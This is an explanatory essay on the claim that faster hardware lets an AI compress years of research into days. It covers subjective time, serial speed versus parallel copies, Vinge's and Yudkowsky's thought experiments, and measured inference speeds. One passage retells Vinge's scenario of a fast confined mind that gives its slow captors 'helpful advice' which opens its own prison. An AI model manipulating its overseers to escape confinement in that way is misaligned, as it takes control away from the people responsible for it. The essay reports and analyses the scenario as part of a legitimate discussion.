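# The argument that faster hardware compresses years of thought into days

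## What the argument claims and how subjective time is counted

A program runs faster on a faster computer. If a program could do the work of a human scientist, fast enough hardware would let it do years of research in days or even hours. Writers on artificial intelligence have made this argument for decades. It is one of the main supports for the idea of a speed superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom distinguishes it from two other kinds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice.

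Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A machine can think as well as a human researcher.
2. Faster hardware can run the same thinking *s* times faster, where *s* is the speedup factor.
3. The results of research depend on the amount of thinking that goes into it.
4. So research that would take a human *Y* years takes the machine *Y*/*s* years.

Whether machines can match human researchers is a large, separate dispute. The argument assumes they can (step 1) and is about what speed adds after that, so the relevant evidence concerns steps 2 and 3. It also concerns whether somebody can afford to run the machine at that speed, a condition the list leaves out.

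Step 2 specifies "the same thinking". A company that gets quicker answers by switching to a smaller, weaker model has not raised *s*, because the thinking has changed too.

On a weak reading, step 3 means that more thinking produces more results. Few people would deny this, but it does not yield *Y*/*s*. That requires a strong reading, on which results depend on thinking alone and nothing else in a project takes up time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a great deal from fast machine researchers, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists other sources of delay: cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to follow one another, and particle physicists already have more theories than they can test with their data. The waiting share is the fraction of a project's calendar time that faster thinking cannot shorten, and a simple formula turns it into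 a limit on the overall gain.

### Years, days and seconds

Calendar time is time as it passes in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of thinking done, measured by how long a human would need to do it. A subjective year is a quantity of work, like a man-hour, and the term does not imply that the machine experiences anything. A machine with a speedup factor of 100 does 100 subjective days of thinking in one calendar day.

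Calendar time equals subjective time divided by *s*, but a "year" of thought can mean a calendar year or a working year. A calendar year has 8,760 hours, and a human researcher spends most of them not working. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts a month of human work as 167 hours, or about 2,000 hours a year. A machine that thinks at human speed and never stops therefore completes about 4.4 human working years in each calendar year, before any gain from faster hardware.

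That factor of 4.4 depends somewhat on which hours count as work. It rises to 5.6 if only six hours a day, five days a week, count as concentrated thought, and falls if the time a mathematician spends thinking about a problem on a walk also counts. It also assumes that the machine always has useful work to do, which is not true when it has to wait for a colleague's reply.

The table gives both kinds of year, with the machine running day and night.

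| Speedup factor *s* | Calendar time for one subjective year (8,760 hours of thought) | Calendar time for one human working year (2,000 hours of thought) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 83 days |
| 10 | 37 days | 8.3 days |
| 50 | 7.3 days | 40 hours |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 20 hours |
| 365 | 1 day | 5.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 7 seconds |

Compressing years into days requires a speedup of only a few hundred. Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers this case, using a room from a Japanese cartoon where a full year passes inside for each day outside, a speedup of 365. A speedup of 83 is enough to fit a working year into a calendar day. Fitting a full subjective year into one hour requires a much larger speedup of 8,760.

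The best-known illustrations use far larger numbers. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times doing a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Five hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to 50,000 hours of thought, or 25 working years, which is ample for a thesis. Eight hours at a million times human speed amount to about 913 years of unbroken thought, for which Bostrom's millennium is a round figure, or 4,000 working years.

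Small speed advantages also add up. Sotala (2012) observes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month over a year, and concludes that the faster mind would outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources.

### How to tell how much a machine has thought

Subjective time can be counted exactly for a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. If the simulation runs through 100 seconds of brain activity in each second of outside time, *s* is 100. Bostrom can give such precise numbers because his illustrations are about emulations.

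Nobody has such an emulation, and the AI systems that now do research are mostly large language models. These programs write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a small piece of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Many models also write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning may be pages long even when the answer is two lines. OpenAI does not show these reasoning tokens as part of the answer but charges for them as output.

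Inference is the running of a finished model, while training is the earlier process in which the model learns from large amounts of data. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission wrote for Congress and the public, explains that a model learns skills in training and applies them in inference. Step 2 concerns the speed of inference. That speed is easy to measure in tokens per second, but converting tokens into subjective time requires a human rate for comparison, and people read, speak and write at quite different rates.

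METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the problem by counting tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how, for most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A two-hour task is one that takes such a person about two hours, however long the machine spends on it. METR uses these lengths to estimate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the time horizon is the amount of "serial human labor" the system can replace, not the time it can keep working by itself, as many readers assume. METR adds that the system is usually much faster than a person on tasks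 it solves.

However, the human time for a task depends on who does it and how the times are averaged. According to the same note, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric one would lengthen the average human times by about a quarter, and top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hired. Someone who already knows a piece of software will also finish sooner than a newcomer. These differences matter little to a claim about a factor of 10,000, but a good deal to a claim that some system works three times as fast as a person.

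Finishing times also mix speed with quality of thought. A faster mind reaches a human researcher's conclusions sooner, while a better one reaches conclusions the researcher would have missed or needs fewer steps to reach the same ones. METR reports that AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It attributes this largely to their taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Only the part of the speedup that comes from writing code more quickly belongs in *s*.

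### One fast mind or many copies

A data centre can also run many instances of a model side by side, which is easy to confuse with running one instance faster. Suppose a firm has 1,000 unrelated mathematics problems that each take one person an hour. A thousand people could finish them in an hour. Suppose the firm also has a faulty computer system in which every repair exposes the next fault, and one person would need 1,000 hours to fix them all. A thousand people would be little help, because nobody can start on the tenth fault until somebody has repaired the ninth. One person working 1,000 times faster would finish either job in an hour, provided the computer kept up.

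Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step needs the result of the last. Parallel copies are instances working at once, which add labour but don't speed up any single line of thought. METR uses much the same distinction to decide what counts as a long task, so it treats the mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A language model needs all the preceding tokens to produce the next one, so it generates a single answer one token at a time. Meanwhile, the same hardware can work on many other people's requests. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that a model's speed is limited by how fast it can produce tokens in sequence, while the hardware's total output can be far higher. The number of tokens a data centre produces per second is therefore a poor measure of how fast any one instance thinks.

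Step 4 of the argument depends on serial speed. Copies can replace it only as far as people or machines can work on parts of the research separately, and research never divides perfectly. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two factories that make the same robot produce twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. More computing power lets a laboratory run more lines of experiment at once, but shortening any one line takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

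Speed looks more valuable than a larger group of minds. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well. The guide considers one exception, that a group brings together people with different knowledge and habits of thought, but mostly discounts it because a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. That reply works only if the system can change its approach at will, an ability that speed alone does not provide.

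Speed may also be the harder of the two to increase. Sotala noted in 2012 that recent advances in computing had come increasingly from doing more operations in parallel. If that continued, he warned, a future computer might have far more processing power than a brain but be unable to convert it directly into speed.

Forecasts of "years of work" often don't separate the speed of each copy of a model from the number of copies. *How much is 1.8 million years of work* discusses a prediction that GPT2030, a hypothetical language model of the year 2030, would perform 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The forecast puts the model's speed at only five times that of a human. Since 2.4 months is a fifth of a year, each copy does one subjective year of work in that time, and the other 1,799,999 years come from running more copies. A problem that takes one person ten years of connected thought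 would still take such a model two calendar years.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes millions of instances of a future model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of the software they use may slow them down. At 10 times human speed, a million copies would together do ten million subjective years of thinking in one calendar year, but the longest single line of thought would span ten subjective years.

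## Thought experiments about fast minds, from Vinge to the present

Nobody has yet observed a mind that does a researcher's thinking thousands of times faster than a person, so for most of its history the argument has rested on thought experiments in which a writer picks a speedup factor and works out what would follow. The usual factors are 10,000 and a million. Writers chose them for quite different purposes, but people often quote them without the cases they came from.

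### Vinge's prisoner and his dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented one of the best-known versions of the argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

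Vinge's paper treats fast thinking as a security problem. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked at home, with limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. He was sure that over a period of years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the captors.

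The prisoner needs to think faster than the captors but doesn't need to be cleverer. The captors also have to keep talking. If they answer one message an hour, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than they do waits 114 subjective years for each reply.

Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, though he did not say why. At a million times human speed, three weeks would still amount to about 57,000 subjective years. He wrote that strong superhumanity would take more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

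Vinge doesn't argue for the answer he plainly expects, and it is hard to disagree with him. But the dog example weakens the argument about research less than it seems to, because the mind in Step 1 is already as good as a human researcher's, and a thousand years of human thinking have added up to a great deal. A researcher can write down today's result and start from it tomorrow, which a dog cannot do. The example does show that speed cannot make up for a missing ability. If some scientific problem is as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, a faster human-level mind will not solve it either, and nobody knows which problems are like that.

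Elsewhere in the same paper, Vinge gives speed a much larger role. He writes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals. This is compatible with the dog example if the ability to simulate must come first and speed then multiplies its value.

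The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about chimpanzees in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A chimpanzee has around a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one. He added that the speed, size, design and number of minds all scale differently. Having more minds, for instance, generally requires more communication, as *Superintelligence 5* notes.

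Philosophers have mostly distinguished speed from intelligence too. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who replied to him in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), also separates the two, and observes that extra computation leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision procedure makes good use of it. A chess program meets that condition if it uses extra time to search further ahead, but not if it would choose the same move anyway and more computation only lets it do so sooner.

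A deadline blurs the distinction between thinking faster and thinking better. If two equally good players have ten seconds a move and one thinks a hundred times faster, the faster one will look like the better player. In research, the deadline may be a rival's publication date or the end of a grant.

### Minds that design their own hardware

Vinge's prisoner thinks at a fixed speed, but in other thought experiments the fast minds design the computers they run on and so keep getting faster. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. It differs from the better-known "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design more intelligent machines. Chalmers notes that, in principle, either could happen without the other.

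Yudkowsky described the speed version in a few lines in November 1996 on Extropians, a mailing list where enthusiasts discussed radical future technologies. He called it "recursive Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Yudkowsky applied that rate to computer power.

Suppose that human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. Machines that think exactly as well and as fast as those engineers now take over. Their first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

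2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After *k* doublings the machines run 2^*k* times faster than at the start, and 4/2^*k* years remain before the four-year mark. At that mark, the number of doublings and the speed both become infinite.

| Doublings completed | Speedup factor | Subjective years of work done | Calendar time left before the four-year mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3 months |
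| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2 minutes |

The row for 20 doublings is more striking than the infinity. On these assumptions, a millionfold speedup takes only forty subjective years of engineering, and the first four doublings take up nearly all the calendar time. These results depend on the assumption that each doubling will keep taking two subjective years.

Robin Hanson, now a well-known economist, briefly objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that computer power does not equal smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

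William Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, replied to both points that evening. He thought the first did not matter, since the scenario starts with machines that already match humans and then need only more speed. But he believed Hanson was right about the second. Engineers in 1996 already designed chips with software that ran on fast computers, and there were many more engineers than a few decades before. The amount of effective thinking that went into chips had therefore grown, while the pace of doubling stayed roughly steady. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce much the same curve, with a doubling time that might be shorter but would still be constant.

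Adding one variable to the series captures the disagreement. If each doubling requires *r* times as much thinking as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long on the calendar, because the designers now think twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's case, *r* is 1 and the total is four years. If *r* is 1.5, the total is still finite, at eight years. If *r* is 2, every doubling takes two calendar years and speed grows at a steady exponential rate, much as Kitchen expected. If *r* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the designers keep getting faster.

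Delays that faster thinking cannot shorten also prevent the speedup from becoming infinite in a finite time. If manufacturing adds one month to each doubling, doublings cannot come more than once a month. The speedup would still pass a million after five years and eight months.

The day after Hanson's message, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay that includes the same series. He said the essay was meant to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than humans would be, and it used speed only to introduce that subject.

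Two years later Hanson challenged the argument again. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. Nothing justified extending the doublings forever, he said, or assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities and the same doubling time. He still thought it useful as a "least-case argument" against people who accept that a million years of progress would make the world unrecognisable but expect the change to come at a comfortable human pace. His reason was that fast enough minds could do those years of thinking in a short time.

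Yudkowsky considered the series pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. Chalmers records that by 2010 the essay was labelled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends or its estimate of a singularity by 2021.

### The same idea as an equation

Yudkowsky came back to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, this time with calculus. Let *y* be the subjective time that researchers have spent so far and *t* the calendar time. If computer speed grows exponentially with research, it equals e^*y* in suitable units. When the researchers run on those same computers, this speed is also the rate at which they accumulate subjective time:

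d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

Here *C* is a constant, and *y* becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. With a doubling time of two subjective years, this happens after about 2.9 calendar years. The series gives four years because its researchers speed up only after each full doubling, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

The equation also works for less optimistic forecasts. One can convert any expected curve of progress for human engineers, including slowdowns, to machine time. Yudkowsky gives the example of a ten-year period in which chips do not improve at all. Researchers running at 64 times human speed would get through it in 57 days.

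Yudkowsky also argued that engineers running on computers would have little in common with engineers merely using them. In 2008 he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received some from 2018. He guessed that the eighteen-month doubling time he was using would change by about a month either way, though he said that he did not work at Intel and could not be sure. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them 64 times faster. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware, and Kitchen had also given design software more credit than Yudkowsky did. If they are right, past progress already includes a good deal of feedback from faster computers, and without it each doubling would have taken human engineers longer than the historical record suggests.

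Yudkowsky's scenario also speeds up the factories, their customers and the investors, and it gives the researchers robotic hands and sensors that keep pace with their thinking. He writes that the inhabitants would hardly notice a jump in speed, except that the planets would seem to move more slowly across the sky. He called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic" and, because it dealt only with faster minds, not even very interesting.

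Chalmers considers a version in which machines gain both speed and intelligence. Every two subjective years, they design successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, on whatever scale measures intelligence. After 20 generations, they would be about a million times faster but only 6.7 times more intelligent. He does not expect the process to reach infinity, because relativity and quantum mechanics appear to rule that out. But he thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might end up far beyond human levels.

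### How much speed physics allows

The most detailed case for a millionfold speedup comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He starts with three measurements of the brain. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off around 15,000 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) of heat. The theoretical minimum for ordinary computing at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit.

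Yudkowsky concludes that a brain could physically run a million times faster without being smaller or colder, and without exotic methods such as quantum computing. If a synaptic operation counts as one bit, the brain uses roughly five million times the minimum energy per operation. A machine working at that minimum could therefore do a million times as many operations in the same time and give off about a fifth as much heat. A machine that needed more than about five bits per operation would give off more heat than the brain, though engineers might be able to cool it.

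Yudkowsky writes in the chapter that a mind running at a million times human speed would experience a year in 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. He later equates a calendar week with 19,500 subjective years, but the correct figure is about 19,200. He probably divided the week by 31 seconds instead of 31.6.

A more recent calculation, based on existing hardware, gives a speedup of 10,000 times. It appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, according to the page, fire only a hundred times a second. Suppose a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion operations a second, it does the work of a million spikes each second,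 10,000 times as many as the neuron fires.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible, not as a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. A cruder device, which recorded only whether each neuron was firing and used fixed circuits to work out which would fire next, would run at full transistor speed. But they doubt it could do a brain's work, and it could not learn because its rules would be wired in.

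The thousand operations cover only passing on a spike. The neuron also has to determine whether to fire, and the two authors know of no agreement on how many transistors that would take. They would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand sequential steps.

The result also depends on which neurons are used for comparison. In the 2008 chapter, the fastest neurons fire ten times as often, so the same calculation gives a speedup of 1,000. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is among the critiques of comparing neurons with chips in this way.

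In the book material, Yudkowsky and Soares use the figure only to argue that human brains are not close to the limits of what is possible, and that even one large advantage might be decisive. For the second claim, they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other societies without having noticeably different brains. But the conquistadors' advantages included weapons and ships, so the example supports the value of an advantage in general more than the value of quick thinking.

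Together, these calculations make a good case that no known law of physics forbids a mind thousands of times, and possibly a million times, faster than a human one. Anyone who thinks the idea is absurd on its face would need to find a mistake in them. They do not show how to build such a machine, what it would cost, or when it might be built.

### Fast minds with slow hands

The usual objection is that a fast mind, even if built, could act on the world only as fast as its tools allow or as fast as people carry out its orders. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky calls this a failure of imagination. No law of nature limits physical work to the speed of human hands. Molecules interact within picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less, and Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million mechanical operations a second.

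Yudkowsky imagines a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside only through very slow mechanical arms. He thinks it would put all its ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. He expects a fast mind to do the same, and describes one possible route to molecular manufacturing that would take about a week.

This answers the claim that slow physical tools must hold a fast mind back forever. It doesn't establish how long the slow stage would last, because the first fast tools have to be made with slow ones. In Yudkowsky's example, the job still takes a week, during which the mind has about 19,200 subjective years to think. He suggests that it might use that time to find a quicker way. But its plan might also fail the first physical test, and it would then have to start another week. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* suggests that enough thought could replace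 most such tests, which the writer Kevin Kelly denies.

Bostrom's 2014 illustrations largely avoid the difficulty of waiting for physical processes, because the passage Milan reproduces gives the emulation work it can do at a desk. At 10,000 times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and can finish its thesis in an afternoon if the subject is one like mathematics or philosophy. If a chapter depends on growing a crop or following patients for a year, the emulation has to wait like everyone else, and the year would feel like 10,000 years.

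In Bostrom's passage, the fast mind mainly watches the outside world in slow motion. When a friend drops a teacup, the mind sees it fall towards the carpet over several hours (a one-metre fall would take closer to an hour and a quarter). While the cup falls, the mind has time to read a couple of scientific papers, take a nap and order a replacement, which would take 27 subjective years to arrive if the shop delivered it the next day.

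## Measured thinking speed, from neurons and chips to current models

Writers of the thought experiments choose the speedup factor, but engineers can measure how fast hardware runs language models. In late 2026, several leading models produced between about 50 and 110 tokens a second in their ordinary modes, and the fastest service for one of them reached 750. By a generous conversion, that is about 16 to 225 times the pace of a person's inner speech. A working year of inner speech would take five days at the slowest of these speeds and nine hours at the fastest, although useful work speeds up by less.

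### From clock cycles to tokens

A clock cycle is the smallest step a chip can take, and a large model needs millions of them for each token. The ratio of chip clock rates to neuron firing rates, which is in the millions, therefore greatly overstates how much faster AI systems think than people.

To produce a token, the computer does the following:

1. It splits the text so far into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers.
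2. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, around a hundred in a large model. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and cannot start until the layer before it has finished.
3. It turns the output of the last layer into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

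A model generates tokens one at a time because each token affects what should follow. After "The experiment", for example, it might write "failed" or "worked", and the rest of the paragraph depends on that choice. Input text already exists, so a model can process its tokens in parallel, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the author adds up the delays on the A100, a chip from NVIDIA. It is a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, and it reaches 1.41 billion cycles a second. Fetching data from its closest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next level 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 cycles. One that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. With 100 layers and two such multiplications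 in sequence per layer, the total is:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens a second, with about 28 million clock cycles for each.

A commenter who works on inference chips accepted this account of GPUs but not the limit. The brain has separate hardware for every connection, while a GPU uses the same circuits for billions of weights in turn. The H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, has about 564,000 circuits that multiply and add. Giving each weight in a 175-billion-weight model its own circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The commenter estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain. It would take around 2,400 times the hardware rumoured to have run one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.

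The reply was that signals need time to cross a machine of that size. With 10^15 circuits, the silicon would cover almost two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit a single shared clock to roughly 300,000 cycles a second. If the brain runs at about 1,000 cycles a second, as the engineer assumed, the speedup is only about 300 times.

The two were describing machines of very different sizes. Silicon for 175 billion weights would cover about 310 square metres, and light crosses a square of that area in about 60 nanoseconds. By the same reasoning, the machine could run at about 17 million cycles a second, or 17,000 times the brain's rate. The engineer would also divide the machine into about 10,000 chips with optical links, so that each group of chips could compute one layer. The whole machine would then not need a single clock, but a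 token would still have to pass through every layer in turn.

The exchange does not rule out a very large speedup on dedicated hardware. But the engineer did not expect anyone to build that hardware, because the same chips are worth more serving many slower requests.

### Why adding chips stops helping

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, made a more careful calculation of how fast existing hardware can run a model. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of this work from June 2025, lists four sources of delay:

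- Arithmetic is the time a chip's cores spend adding and multiplying.
- Memory access is the time it takes to move the weights from the chip's memory to its cores.
- Network transfer is the time it takes to send data between chips, and it grows with the amount of data.
- Latency is the fixed delay in starting an operation or an exchange, however small. On a machine with eight H100s, combining the chips' results takes at least 30 microseconds under one common protocol, even if the result is a single byte.

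Latency turns out to matter most for fast inference. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, shows why. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, so it would need 42 milliseconds to read all the weights once, and it has to do so for every token. (The model would not actually fit on one H100, which holds 80 gigabytes.)

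Spreading the weights over *N* chips divides the reading time by *N*. But the chips must then combine their results four times in each of the model's 80 layers, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. The efficient way to cut up a matrix is along both its dimensions, so an exchange involves about √*N* chips, not all *N*. In the simplest version of Erdil's model that includes these exchanges, the time per token in milliseconds is:

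42/*N* + 0.64 × (√*N* − 1)

The 0.64 comes from 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and two microseconds per exchange for each additional chip.

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 ms | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
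| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

This model answers fastest on 26 chips, and adding more makes each answer slower. A laboratory with a million chips can run many copies of the model, but it cannot use them all to speed up a single copy.

The same formula shows how speed depends on the hardware and the model. When the number of chips is at its best value, and the model is large, the time per token is roughly proportional to:

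(number of layers × delay per exchange)^(2/3) × (size of model / memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory. The model's speed rises only with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model 26% faster. Halving the delay per exchange makes it 59% faster. Erdil compares the cube-root relationship with results from Groq's chips, which read their memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as fast as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on NVIDIA chips.

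Larger models are slower. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it tends to, the formula gives a speed that falls with the square root of model size. Measurements on Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best, and scaling up from the smallest model's time gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. A model with a hundred times as many weights would run at about a tenth of the speed. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, while many newer models use only some of them. Still, if better thinking requires a larger model, it will be somewhat slower.

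Erdil compared three generations of NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100, and found that each new one raised a model's speed by only about 25% at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about three generations. In the thought experiments, by contrast, every doubling of computer power doubles the speed of thought. Much of the progress in chips has gone into doing more work in parallel, as Sotala warned it might.

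### Paying for speed and guessing ahead

A provider can serve the same model faster at a higher price. Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use it for many customers' tokens in the same pass, so large batches of requests are cheap. But large batches also create more data for the chips to exchange, which slows every request in the batch. Smaller batches spread over more chips are faster but cost more per token.

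According to Epoch AI, each doubling of the cost per token would quadruple the speed indefinitely if there were no latency, but latency limits the gains. Erdil calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, could reach at most 122 tokens a second on H100s at any price, twice the 61 of a setup that balances speed and cost. Providers' actual choices suggested that customers were willing to pay a lot for that speed, since the choices were consistent with a model in which a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much.

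Speculative decoding is a software method that avoids part of the delay. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and because the draft already exists, the large model can check all of them in one pass. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the likelihoods the two models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement. The resulting text provably follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the speedup counts fully towards *s*.

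If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, drafts of five tokens yield about 3.4 tokens per pass on average, by Erdil's formula. Longer drafts raise the average toward a limit of five, because the small model eventually makes a bad guess. Drafting also takes time. Erdil found that the method roughly doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token. A better drafting model would raise the limit, but if it guessed right almost every time, there would be little need for the large model.

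### Speeds in late 2026

The best outside measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports about 110 tokens a second for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and about 57 for the slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon. Its page on Anthropic's strongest public model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, gives 103 tokens a second.

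Anthropic also sells a fast mode. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts its speed at up to 2.5 times the normal rate, which would be around 260 tokens a second. OpenAI's fast mode also runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to its *Fast mode* documentation, and a tier called Ultrafast is for customers who want more speed.

In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a tier for the model GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The website SummarizeMeeting reported about 1,000 tokens a second for Codex Spark, a smaller OpenAI model, but switching to a smaller model does not raise *s*.

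GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful case for step 2 of the argument because the same model runs at two speeds. The faster version runs on chips from Cerebras. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that a GPU loses time moving weights between its processor and separate memory. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so the weights stay next to the circuits that use them. A large model occupies several wafers, and its tokens pass from one to the next. Er reports no loss of quality. These figures come from the vendors, but they describe the kind of gain the argument requires, in which a change of hardware makes the same thinking many times faster.

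Models can also run faster on ordinary chips. In October, Harris (2026) reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that a newer model ran at up to eight times the standard speed on NVIDIA's ordinary Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI had used its own models to help optimise the software. This is a small real instance of Chalmers's speed explosion, although people directed the work and the chips stayed the same.

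### From tokens to working years

To convert these speeds into subjective time, suppose a researcher thinks in words at 150 a minute, about the pace of ordinary speech. A working year of 2,000 hours then contains 18 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 24 million tokens, or 3.3 tokens per second of work.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Speed relative to inner speech | Calendar time for one working year of inner speech | Origin of the speed |
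|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 16 | 5.1 days | Calculated from OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 57 | 17 | 4.9 days | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 31 | 2.7 days | Artificial Analysis |
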